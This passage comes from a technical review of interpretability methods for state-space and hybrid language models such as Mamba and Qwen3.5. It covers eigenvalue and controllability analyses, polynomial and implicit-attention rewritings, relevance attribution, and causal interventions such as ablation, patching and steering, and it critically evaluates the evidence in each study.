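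Wu and colleagues used their analysis to redesign the model. Adding a convolution over three neighbouring tokens raised its score on a code-search benchmark from 25.3 to 30.3 and its F1 score on type inference from 59.2 to 60.0. A version with eight kernels per direction in each layer instead of one scored higher, at 31.3 and 61.2. These improvements, averaged over three training runs, are real, but they only weakly support the diagnosis. The convolution helped least on type inference, the task it was meant to improve, and the improved model had more high-pass kernels in its early layers than the original. Filtering the high frequencies out of a trained kernel and measuring the effect would test the diagnosis more directly.

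### Adding the writes and readouts

Eigenvalues show how long a state persists, but not how strongly an input enters it or how strongly an output depends on it. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *X-VMAMBA*, include all three in a controllability score for Mamba models that classify images. In control theory, controllability describes how far inputs can steer a system's state.

They first measured each image patch's effect on the final state. The heatmaps lit up at the corners, where the scans of the image start and end, simply because earlier contributions had decayed. The classifier averages the outputs from all positions, so they switched to the summed effect of patch $k$ on every output from its own position onwards:

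$$\lVert C_k B_k\rVert + \sum_{j>k}\bigl\lVert C_j\,\bar A_{j-1}\cdots\bar A_{k+1}\,B_k\bigr\rVert.$$

A faster version for diagonal layers uses the controllability Gramian, which sums the squared effects of an input over all future steps. For one coordinate with eigenvalue $a$, the sum is $C^2B^2/(1-a^2)$. The factor $1/(1-a^2)$ is about 5 for $a = 0.9$ and 50 for $a = 0.99$. The formula assumes that $a$ stays constant after the patch arrives, but in Mamba it changes. Both scores also treat the matrices as fixed, so they miss the effect a patch has when it sets the step size and erases earlier content.

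On mammograms, skin images and blood cells, the first score was spread widely across the image in early layers and concentrated on lesions or particular cells in later ones. Mabrok and Zafari call controllability "faithful by construction", but they did not mask high-scoring patches to see whether the diagnosis changed. Their score is exact, at most, for the linear path through one layer, and it does not measure whether later layers use what passes along that path.

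### Where the same spectrum gives different results

Rickenbach and colleagues report a result in their appendix that limits how far any eigenvalue spectrum can explain performance. A softmax transformer pretrained before learning CIFAR-10 and IMDb was far more accurate than their own softmax model, yet the two had nearly the same eigenvalue distribution. They suggest that pretraining teaches the model to forget at the right moments, which cannot be seen in the distribution.

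The equations of a Mamba layer allow much larger differences, because its eigenvalues depend only on $A$ and the step sizes. Replacing every $B_t$ and $C_t$ with random numbers would ruin what the layer writes to and reads from its state, but its eigenvalues for the same input would not change. A coordinate with an eigenvalue of 0.999 might hold the subject of a sentence, a count of open brackets or nothing useful. Finding which earlier tokens affect an output requires multiplying the eigenvalue products by the corresponding $C_t$ and $B_j$, which gives a separate weight for every pair of positions.

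## Rewriting the forward pass so that the nonlinearity can be read

The forward pass computes an output from an input, and a layer's eigenvalues describe only the linear part of that computation. To include the nonlinear part, researchers have rewritten the forward pass in equivalent forms whose terms are easier to interpret. One form expands the activation function into powers, which makes the output a polynomial in the modes of the state. Another treats gates and activations as fixed multipliers, which makes the output a weighted sum over earlier tokens. Both can reproduce a layer's output exactly, but the polynomial becomes unmanageable in deep models, and the weighted sum is valid only for the input it was computed from.

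### From modes to products of modes

*An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026) derives the polynomial for S4D-Lin, a version of S4D in which mode $n$ has the eigenvalue $-\tfrac12 + i\pi n$ before discretisation. All modes decay at the same rate and differ only in frequency. With the step size of 0.01 that the paper uses throughout, each mode keeps 99.5% of its amplitude per step, which gives a time constant of 200 steps.

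Their model has one S4D layer, a GELU activation, an average over all time steps and a linear map to one score per class. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Split the state into modes. With a single input channel, the amplitude of mode $i$ follows $\mu_i(k) = \lambda_i\,\mu_i(k-1) + b_i u_k$, where $u_k$ is the input at step $k$. From a zero start, the amplitude is $b_i\sum_{j\le k}\lambda_i^{k-j}u_j$, a weighted sum of past inputs.
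2. Mix the modes. Each feature $y(k)$ is the real part of $\sum_i \alpha_i\mu_i(k)$, where training sets the coefficients $\alpha_i$. The real part is half the sum of a complex number and its conjugate, so the conjugates $\bar\mu_i$ enter the formula too.
3. Expand the activation in powers, $a_0 + a_1 y + a_2 y^2 + \cdots$.
4. Multiply out. The term $y^2$ contains products of two modes, such as $\mu_i\mu_j$ and $\mu_i\bar\mu_j$, and $y^r$ contains products of $r$ modes.
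5. Average over time and apply the final linear map.

The third step is a *Carleman embedding*, which replaces a nonlinear function of $y$ with a linear function of the infinitely long list $1, y, y^2, y^3, \dots$. For GELU, the expansion is

$$\mathrm{GELU}(y) = 0.5\,y + 0.399\,y^2 - 0.066\,y^4 + 0.010\,y^6 - \cdots$$

The power series of GELU around zero has no odd powers above the first, because $\mathrm{GELU}(y) - \mathrm{GELU}(-y) = y$. The general formula allows terms that multiply three modes together, but these terms are zero for GELU.

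A case with two modes and a squared activation shows what the products add. Let both modes have an eigenvalue of 0.5, and let each receive its own input, which alternates between 1.5 and −1.5. Each mode then settles into alternating between 1 and −1. If the feature is $y = \mu_1 + \mu_2$, the activation gives

$$y^2 = \mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + 2\mu_1\mu_2.$$

The two inputs can rise and fall together or in opposition:

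| Average over time of | Together | In opposition |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_1 + \mu_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $2\mu_1\mu_2$ | 2 | −2 |
| $y^2$ | 4 | 0 |

A linear readout followed by averaging gives 0 in both cases. The squares show that both modes are active, but only the cross term depends on their relative timing. GELU also separates the two cases, with averages of about 0.95 and 0.

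### Sinusoids and neural recordings

Shikder and colleagues first trained the model on artificial signals of 900 time steps. One class contained a 15 Hz sinusoid in strong noise, another a 20 Hz sinusoid, and the last only noise. The sinusoids had random amplitudes and phases. Only a few modes differed clearly between classes in their energy, which is the squared magnitude summed over time. A single mode with a frequency near the 15–20 Hz band separated all three classes well.

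They conclude that this task needs only the linear recurrence. The recurrence does separate the frequencies, but measuring their energy requires a squared quantity, the product $\mu_i\bar\mu_i$. A sinusoid with a random phase is as likely to push a mode up as down at any given step. The mode's amplitude therefore averages to zero in every class, so a linear readout could not tell the classes apart by their averages.

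The second test used SelfRegulationSCP1, a set of neural recordings in two classes. Shikder and colleagues trained a layer with 64 modes and 64 features, keeping the eigenvalues fixed. They measured performance by the output margin, the difference between the two class scores. The linear term explained 83% of the margin, and a second-order approximation explained 94%. The full activation explained 100% by construction, since it is the model itself.

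The product of modes 4 and 8, averaged over time, also had different distributions in the two classes. The product therefore carries information about the class, but this does not show how much the readout relies on it. Truncating the expansion removes all products of two modes at once, so it tests their combined contribution rather than that of any particular pair. The analysis left out recordings that the model misclassified, so it cannot show what goes wrong in those cases.

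The second-order approximation is a quadratic fitted to the activation, not the power series cut off after $y^2$. The power series converges slowly for values as far from zero as those in the earlier example with two modes moving together. There, $y$ alternates between 2 and −2, and GELU averages about 0.95, but cutting the series off after the second, fourth, sixth and eighth powers gives 1.60, 0.53, 1.17 and 0.87. Shikder and colleagues therefore rescaled the features, clipped them to between −1 and 1, and fitted the quadratic by weighted least squares. The 94% measures how well a fitted quadratic can replace GELU on this task, not how much the second-order term contributes to the exact expansion.

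The paper also describes the modes as waves travelling around a ring of oscillators. The oscillators' equations are nonlinear in their phases, but a change of variables makes them linear and identical in form to S4D's recurrence. The ring comes from choosing Fourier waves as the spatial patterns of the modes. S4D does not specify these patterns, as Shikder and colleagues acknowledge. Another choice would give a different picture with exactly the same outputs, so the waves help visualize the computation but are not a finding about the trained model.

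### How the polynomial grows with depth

Shikder and colleagues present the formula as an end-to-end account of S4D's computation and suggest that it could predict outputs without running the model. The account is complete for their network, which has only one recurrence, one activation and an average over time. But using the formula requires every mode's amplitude at every step, which is what running the recurrence computes.

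Language models stack many such layers. If a quadratic replaces the activation in each layer, the first layer's output has degree 2 in its modes. The second layer's state is a linear function of that output, and squaring it gives degree 4. Four layers give degree 16. The table counts the possible terms for 64 modes and their conjugates, which make 128 variables:

| Layers | Degree | Possible terms |
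|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8,385 |
| 2 | 4 | about 12 million |
| 3 | 8 | about 2.4 trillion |
| 4 | 16 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

These figures are too low for a real stack because they include only products of modes at a single time step. A second-layer state adds up first-layer outputs from many steps, so squaring it also multiplies modes from different times. Many coefficients may be negligible, but identifying them requires a method that does not list every coefficient. Normalisation layers also divide by a square root, which is not a polynomial and needs its own approximation.

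Shikder and colleagues leave the extension to Mamba for future work. Mamba's transitions depend on the input, so its mode amplitudes are already nonlinear in the input before any activation, and even the first-order term no longer has a simple meaning.

### Unrolling a selective layer into attention weights

A selective layer has a simpler exact form if its transitions are treated as known numbers. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unroll the recurrence for one channel from a zero state:

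$$h_1 = \bar B_1x_1, \qquad h_2 = \bar A_2\bar B_1x_1 + \bar B_2x_2, \qquad h_3 = \bar A_3\bar A_2\bar B_1x_1 + \bar A_3\bar B_2x_2 + \bar B_3x_3.$$

Multiplying by the readout $C_i$ gives $y_i = \sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}x_j$, with

$$\alpha_{ij} = C_i\,\bigl(\bar A_i\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_{j+1}\bigr)\,\bar B_j.$$

The input matrix $\bar B_j$ writes token $j$ into the state, the transitions determine how much of it survives until step $i$, and $C_i$ reads out what remains. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ form the *implicit attention matrix*. Like a transformer's attention matrix, it has one weight for each pair of positions, but the weights need not be positive and each row need not add up to 1, because there is no softmax.

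For a three-token example, take the gated update $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_tx_t$ with $C_t = 1$. Let the inputs be 10, 0 and 2 and the gates 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The state goes from 10 to 1 to 1.1. The weights are:

| Output | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1 = 10$ | 1 | – | – |
| $y_2 = 1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| $y_3 = 1.1$ | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the last row by the inputs gives contributions of 0.9, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the correct output of 1.1. Token 2 has the largest weight but contributes nothing because its value is 0. It still has a large effect on the output, because its gate erases 90% of what token 1 stored. Replacing token 2 with a filler token whose gate is 0 changes the weights in the last row to 0.9, 0 and 0.1 and raises the output from 1.1 to 9.2.

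The matrix is therefore exact for the given input but does not predict what happens when a token changes. In Mamba, each token supplies both a value and the gates, but the unrolled formula counts only its contribution through the value. Ali and colleagues make the token's effect on the gates explicit by writing the weight as a function of the input.

### From one layer to the whole model

Each channel of each layer has its own implicit attention matrix. The 370-million-parameter Mamba mentioned in *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) has 48 layers and a width of 1,024, so it has tens of thousands of these matrices per text. Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the channels of each layer, add the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results for successive layers. Because the weights can be negative, 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another average to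 zero, even if the next layer uses the two channels differently. The product also leaves out the gates and activations around each recurrence.

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) includes those parts by writing gates, activations and normalisation as diagonal matrices that depend on the input. Mamba's activation, for example, is $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. If $\sigma(x)$ is treated as a fixed number, the activation multiplies $x$ by it. Applying this to every nonlinear part turns a block into one matrix for each input, apart from constant terms. The same formulation covers Griffin and RWKV, two other models with gated linear recurrences.

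A decomposition can add up to the exact output and still give the wrong result when the input changes. This kind of exactness is easy to achieve, because any function that is zero at zero can be written as its input times a multiplier that depends on the input. For example, squaring 3 multiplies it by 3, but if the multiplier stays at 3, the predicted output for an input of 4 is 12 instead of 16.

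Pitorro and Treviso found that fixed multipliers do not directly separate the tokens in Mamba where a short convolution combines several neighbouring tokens before SiLU. The SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. For example, $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) + \mathrm{SiLU}(-2)$ is about 1.52, but $\mathrm{SiLU}(2-2)$ is 0. Their method, LaTIM, nevertheless applies SiLU to each token's part separately, because this was more accurate than the alternatives they tried. In a 48-layer Mamba-2, the average error grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last.

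To remove the error, they took out this activation and trained the model further. The decomposition then had zero error, and the model's score for German-to-English translation hardly changed, from 83.4 to 83.3, so the activation was unnecessary for that task. The decomposition was still specific to each input because the output gate and the input-dependent transitions remained.

### Passing relevance backwards

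Attribution methods give each token or pixel a relevance score for one particular output. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, start with a standard recipe, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. They then change the derivative so that the relevance scores add up to the model's output, a property called conservation. Three parts of Mamba violate it:

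- **SiLU:** The method treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, so the relevance of $x$ equals the relevance of $x\,\sigma(x)$.
- **The recurrence:** The method treats $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants, which turns the selective layer into an ordinary linear recurrence for this input.
- **The output gate:** Even after the first two changes, the gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The standard recipe counts such a product twice, just as $x$ times the derivative of $x^2$ is $2x^2$. The method therefore halves the relevance.

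In the three-token example, MambaLRP would give the erasing token a relevance of 0, because it treats the gate as a constant. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, deal with this by explaining the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a reference input, such as random noise. If both factors of a product $ab$ change from their reference values $a_0$ and $b_0$, the total change is

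$$\Delta(ab) = b_0\,\Delta a + a_0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

MambaLIFT gives the first term to $a$ and the second to $b$, and divides the last equally between them.

If the reference differs from the example only in having the filler token in place of token 2, the factor that preserves the state at step 2 changes from 1 in the reference to 0.1 in the example, while the stored value remains 10. The product falls by 9, and the rule attributes the entire fall to the eraser's gate. This attribution is correct, but it depends on the reference. If the reference also has a value of 0 for token 1, the product rises from 0 to 1, and the rule attributes 5.5 to token 1 and −4.5 to the gate. In both cases, the attributions sum to the change in the product.

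### Testing the attributions

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. The usual test removes or replaces parts of the input in order of relevance. If the order is right, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant parts go first and slowly when the least relevant go first. Ali and colleagues tested their class-specific method this way on a Mamba image classifier. Average accuracy was 16.6% with the most relevant pixels removed first and 39.6% with the least relevant removed first. An established method for a transformer gave 15.4% and 48.1%, but Ali and colleagues caution that such figures do not show which model is easier to explain.

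Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the difference between the areas under the two output curves, so higher is better. On ImageNet images, MambaLRP scored 4.72, compared with 2.68 for the method of Ali and colleagues and −0.02 for the unmodified derivative. Removing one rule at a time showed which changes mattered:

| Version of MambaLRP | Film-review sentences | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.98 | 4.72 |
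| Without the SiLU rule | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| Without the output-gate rule | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| Without the recurrence rule | 0.58 | 0.14 |

Treating the transitions as constants made the ranking much better, even though it ignores how tokens set those transitions. This is probably because derivatives describe very small changes, while the test replaces whole tokens or patches. The result supports using the method to rank inputs, but a ranking that is good on average can still miss individual tokens that act mainly through the gates.

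Other tests use tasks with known answers. Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to copy 50-token strings, so that each output token has an obvious source. On Mamba-2, LaTIM identified the sources with an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.49 for implicit attention. On the original Mamba, the best version of LaTIM reached only 0.47, still above MambaLRP's 0.22.

The translation test compared the methods' token links with correct word alignments. In the smaller of two original Mamba models, LaTIM's best single layer had an error rate of 0.46, and implicit attention's best layer had 0.84. When the methods combined all layers, MambaLRP had a lower error rate than LaTIM, 0.50 against 0.68. LaTIM's advantage is therefore in describing individual layers, and following information through the whole stack is harder. These tests also assume that the model uses the sources a person would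 expect. The same caution applies to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026), which compares MambaLRP's maps with recordings of where people look.

Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT with MambaLRP on 1,000 ImageNet images they had not used for tuning. When the test replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT led by 4.16 to 3.88 on a small image model and by 3.81 to 3.72 on a larger one. With blurred pixels, the two methods scored about the same. The models had no output gate and only one state number per channel, so the results may not carry over to language models.

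The relevance scores added up almost perfectly, but very different maps can meet that condition. Maps made with a black reference and with an average-colour reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11. Kakati and Puhan also reset individual mechanisms to their reference values and compared the change in output with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned. With noise references, the correlation was 0.29 for the content entering the state, −0.09 for the selection parameters and −0.11 for memory. Memory received 30% of the total relevance, but disabling it throughout the model raised the class score on average. They conclude that the decomposition does not estimate the effects of interventions, so causal questions still require changing the model's internal states directly.

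### Both rewritings on the same network

The trade-off is visible in a network small enough to write out. Suppose a recurrence has the state $s = 0.9x_1 + x_2$ after two tokens, and two successive layers each square what they receive. Leaving out the second layer's memory, the output is $s^4$. The first rewriting gives

$$0.656\,x_1^4 + 2.916\,x_1^3x_2 + 4.86\,x_1^2x_2^2 + 3.6\,x_1x_2^3 + x_2^4.$$

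This holds for all inputs and shows general properties of the network. For instance, reversing the sign of both inputs never changes the output, because every term has even degree.

The second rewriting uses a multiplier computed from one particular input. For $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the state is 1.9 and the multiplier is fixed at $1.9^3$, or 6.86. The first token contributes 6.17 and the second 6.86, which add up to the correct output of 13.03. If $x_1$ rises to 2, the same multiplier gives 19.2, but the correct output is 61.5.

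With 100 tokens instead of two, the polynomial has 4,421,275 terms, while the second rewriting still needs only one weight per token. For a Mamba with 48 layers, only the second is practical, and its weights have to be recomputed for every text.

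## Causal interventions on trained state-space and hybrid language models

The direct way to find out what a component of a model does is to change its activity and observe the output. *Ablation* removes the activity, usually by setting it to zero. *Activation patching* replaces it with the same component's activity from when the model processed a different text. *Steering* amplifies or adds to it to push the output in a chosen direction. None of these methods requires finding fixed points or computing eigenvalues, so they work on a stack of linear recurrences as well as on a transformer.

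A recurrent model offers more places to intervene. One can change the stream of vectors that passes from layer to layer, a gate, or the hidden state itself, and do so at one time step or at all of them. Take again the gated update $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_tx_t$ with inputs 10, 0 and 2 and gates 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and change one thing at step 2:

| Change at step 2 | State at step 2 | State at step 3 |
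|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.1 |
| Layer's output set to 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Gate set to 0 | 10 | 9.2 |
| State set to 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

Setting the output to zero for one step hides the state from the layers above during that step but doesn't change the state itself. Changes to the gate or the state persist into later steps.

Because the state update is linear, a change to the state is easy to follow. If the text stays the same, adding $\delta$ to the state at step $s$ adds $A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{s+1}\,\delta$ to the state at step $t$, whatever else the state contains. In the table, adding 4 at step 2 adds 3.6 at step 3. In the one-unit tanh network, the same change could fade or flip the stored bit, depending on the state's value at the time. Linearity leaves fixed-point analysis with little to find, but it makes interventions more predictable, at least until the change reaches the nonlinear functions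 between layers.

The earliest interventions on Mamba used tools developed for transformers. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) lists several. In 2024, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau adapted a method for locating and editing facts, and traced factual associations to Mamba's middle layers. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted the search for the circuit that completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports that Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried a wider set of tools on recurrent models, and that several worked there too. Later studies have used such tools to work out what the recurrent layers do.

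### A key-value table inside Mamba

The clearest mechanism so far comes from a small task. In associative recall, a model receives pairs of keys and values, such as A 6 B 3 C 7, and then one of the keys. If the key is B, the correct output is 3. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, stripped a one-layer Mamba of its gates, activation functions, normalisation and decay. This leaves a short convolution followed by plain linear attention, which solves the task as follows:

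1. The convolution combines each token with the one before it. It copies the current token and shifts the previous one forward by a step, so at the position of 3 the layer has both B and 3.
2. The layer writes 3 into the state as a value, with B as its key.
3. When B appears again, the layer uses it as a query. The query matches the stored key B, and the state returns 3.

Without the convolution, key and value would never be in the same place at the same time.

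With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, an exact table of this kind would need over a million entries. The trained model compresses it by representing tokens as much shorter vectors that are nearly at right angles. Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, which stores each item at an address computed from its key. The entries of the state look random, but multiplying the state by matrices built from the model's weights projects it back onto the vocabulary and recovers the original key-value pairs.

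Many sets of weights implement the same circuit, because a rotation in one matrix can cancel a rotation in the next. Koren and colleagues therefore examined combinations of weights that such rotations leave unchanged. In the trained linear model, these combinations had almost exactly the predicted structure, in which the circuit matches the current token against stored previous tokens and only the stored values reach the output. A block with just the recurrence and a two-token convolution achieved nearly perfect recall but failed completely without the convolution.

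Because the account specifies what the state stores, it also predicts when recall will fail. Let the state have $D \times N$ entries, up to a constant factor, and let it hold $N_f$ facts. The correct value gets a score of about 1. The other facts add noise to every token's score, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N_f/(ND)}$. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the largest noise score is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ standard deviations, and the correct value has to beat it. The probability of success is then roughly

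$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A more accurate version replaces $N_f$ with $N_f + N$ for a single query. With 16 facts, 1,024 tokens and $N = 16$, that version gives:

| $D$ | Predicted recall |
|---|---|
| 16 | 19% |
| 32 | 61% |
| 64 | 97% |
| 128 | over 99.9% |

At $D = 64$, doubling the number of facts lowers the prediction to 81%. Increasing the vocabulary almost fiftyfold, to 50,000 tokens, lowers it only to 84%. Koren and colleagues also prove that, at a given numerical precision, any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs a state size at least proportional to $N_f\log V$, so the mechanism is close to the best possible.

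To test the law, Koren and colleagues trained models with many combinations of $D$ and $N$ and kept the best of several runs for each. The linear models' accuracies closely followed the predicted curve, and further tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and sequences of up to 4,000 agreed with it. Stacking layers helped as much as enlarging the state, as the theory predicts. A full Mamba followed a curve of the same shape, but only after they roughly halved one constant to make it fit, so for the full model the law is a fitted description rather than a prediction. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall fell as the number of facts grew and the largest state retained the most, which agrees with the theory only qualitatively.

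The content of the layer's state and the way a query retrieves it explain the layer's behavior. Fixed points add nothing to this explanation, as with any linear attention without decay.

### Which heads matter for the state sink

Koren and colleagues knew exactly what their model had to compute, but nobody knows this for ordinary text, so researchers often look for components with striking activity and ablate them. Jiang and Zhang tested this approach on the *state sink*, the tendency of Mamba's step size $\Delta_t$ to be unusually large at boundary tokens such as newlines and the start-of-text marker. A large step size makes a layer overwrite much of its state. In the original Mamba, each channel has its own step size, whereas Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and all channels in a head share one step size.

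In a Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the step size of 254 heads, about 5% of the total, rose specifically at the opening marker. Silencing the output of these heads raised the model's loss on the next eight tokens by 1.70 nats more than silencing random heads did. A rise of that size typically cuts the probability of the correct token to about 18% of what it was.

They then selected a second set of heads by highest activation alone. This set shared only 13 heads with the first, but silencing it did at least as much damage. The table gives the extra loss, in nats, compared with silencing random heads. A negative number means less damage than silencing random heads.

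| Model and tokens scored | Selection A (specific to the marker) | Selection B (highest activation) | A without shared heads | B without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, after the marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3 billion, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7 billion, after the marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7 billion, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

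Jiang and Zhang conclude that a search of this kind finds a circuit but not the only one. The table clearly shows that such a search can be incomplete, since selection A missed heads that matter in three of the four rows. The evidence for several separate circuits is weaker. Only in the last row do both selections still do damage when the heads they share are excluded, and even there the two sets could be parts of one larger mechanism. Showing that they are alternatives would require removing one set, keeping the other, and finding that the model still works.

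Jiang and Zhang also kept selection A fixed and varied the kind of intervention. In the two Mamba-2 models, silencing the heads' outputs raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Removing the part of the step size that responds to the input changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. So the heads matter, but the response to boundary tokens that was used to select them contributes little. In the original Mamba, setting the whole step size of the selected channels to zero raised the loss after the marker by 3.02 nats at 130 million parameters and 1.71 at 2.8 billion. That intervention was harsher, though, because it stops a channel from writing anything.

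The selected heads also affect retrieval. Jiang and Zhang hid a short fact in a text of 1,024 tokens and counted a trial as a success if the model gave the correct answer a high enough probability. Both the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba succeeded in 30 of 30 trials. They succeeded in none after the selected heads or channels were ablated, while ablating a random set of the same size did not impair retrieval. In a stricter control, Jiang and Zhang ablated other components with similarly large step sizes. Mamba-2 still retrieved the fact, but Mamba again failed every time, so Mamba's failure is not specific to the state sink.

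### Steering an apparent bottleneck

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a layer that limits the performance of a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They split the weights into components that the model uses sparsely and measured the entropy of this use, which is high when the use is spread over many components. Entropy peaked at layer 20, which they interpret as a bottleneck that forces varied information through a small set of parameters.

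Within that layer, they selected 668 of 768 directions that varied strongly with the step size and zeroed each one separately. For 435 of them, next-token accuracy fell by at least 2%. Their steering method multiplies activity by 5 in these 435 directions and by 2 in another 155 where zeroing had little effect. They tuned these settings on general text only, and report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, success at finding a hidden fact rose from 84% to 92%.

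Some of the reported results are inconsistent. Mamba's average gain is reported as 23.32%, but its largest gain, on the instruction-following test IFEval, is reported as 17.5%. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so either the two figures use different measures or one of them is wrong. A separate comparison lists the same IFEval score, 72.5%, for Mamba with and without steering. In that comparison, steering random directions in layer 20 lowered the score to 67%, and steering neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. These results show that steering a badly chosen target lowers the score, but they do not show that steering the chosen target improves it.

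The diagnosis is also uncertain. The method amplifies 590 of the 768 directions (77%), which is hard to reconcile with a narrow channel. Conference slides by Sunku Mohan and colleagues place the bottleneck 83% to 90% of the way through five Mamba models of different sizes, which would be notably consistent. But the slides describe low entropy as the sign of a bottleneck, while the paper relies on a peak.

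Sunku Mohan and colleagues then trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It scored 95% on Pathfinder, a test of whether a path connects two points in an image, compared with 60% for the original. But Stable-Mamba combines seven changes, including state updates on several time scales and a form of sparse attention, and they say they lacked the computing power to ablate each one separately. Several of these changes could help any Mamba model with long inputs, so the improvement doesn't confirm that layer 20 was the problem.

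### Editing a single write

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, intervenes at a much finer scale, on the individual items that a layer writes to its state. Most of the experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Gated DeltaNet updates its state by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_tk_t^{\top}) + \beta_t\,v_tk_t^{\top}.$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ makes the whole state decay, and the bracket erases some of what the state holds under the key $k_t$. If $\beta_t = 1$ and the key has length 1, the old value is erased completely. A layer that stores "garden" under the key "Alice" and then writes "kitchen" under the same key keeps only "kitchen", whereas plain linear attention would return the sum of the two values.

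Young trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary and reconstructs each activity pattern from a few of its entries. Each entry in this dictionary is an outer product of two vectors, like $v_tk_t^{\top}$, so it can replace a write. Young replaced writes with the dictionary entry most active at that point and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the replacement kept the predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did.

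Doing better than deletion is a modest standard. In layer 9, the median difference from the original predictions was 0.40 with the replacement and 1.09 with deletion, so more than a third of the damage remained. Young's formula for the effects of an edit is more impressive. Adding a small matrix $\varepsilon\,vw^{\top}$ to the state should change a token's score at a later step $t$ by about

$$\varepsilon\,(\alpha_t\alpha_{t-1}\cdots\alpha_{s+1})\,(w\cdot q_t)\,(v\cdot u),$$

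where $s$ is the step of the edit, $q_t$ is the later query and $u$ is the token's vector in the output layer. This is the linear rule for following a change to the state, except that it leaves out the erasing term and the nonlinear functions in the layers above. It has no fitted parameters, yet for the typical entry among the eight that Young tested, it explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes.

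Young also used the formula to select a direction to write into the state, then wrote it at three consecutive steps at three times the usual strength. Tokens that the unmodified model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, compared with a third before.

Training runs that differed only in their random seed produced dictionaries with similar numbers of each type of entry, but fewer than 1% of individual entries matched across runs. So although an entry is useful for working with the state, there is little reason to think it is one of the model's own units of memory.

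### What the recurrent layers add to a hybrid

Qwen3.5's attention layers can look up earlier tokens directly, so it isn't obvious what the recurrent layers contribute to retrieval. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) removes each type of layer from Qwen3.5 in turn. Removing the attention layers does more harm to performance on retrieval questions, while removing the recurrent layers does more harm to language modelling. The comparison is crude because three-quarters of the layers are recurrent, so removing them takes away much more of the model.

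Zeng and colleagues examined how different layers contribute to a single retrieval. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value of one key. When they removed all the layers above a chosen point, accuracy stayed at chance until the remaining layers included attention layer 19, which performs the lookup.

They then patched the three recurrent layers just before it. When they copied in these layers' output at the last token from a prompt about a different key, the model answered that prompt's question in 99% of cases, although its own question had not changed. Patching any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. Copying only the three layers' hidden states, while the model still processed its own last token, also redirected 99% of answers. Copying the input to these layers at the last token redirected none.

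The hidden state therefore holds the key to be looked up, and the recurrent layers use it to form the attention layer's query. A further test confirmed this by mixing two runs, one with the three recurrent layers and one without. Attention layer 19 favoured the right entry only about half the time when the query came from the run without them, but always did so when the dictionary's keys came from that run instead.

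Ablation alone would have missed this role. Removing the three layers cut layer 19's attention to the right entry from 83% to 6%, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. The task also requires little recurrent memory. Each prompt ends with the beginning of an answer that repeats the key, so the state has to hold the key for only a couple of tokens.

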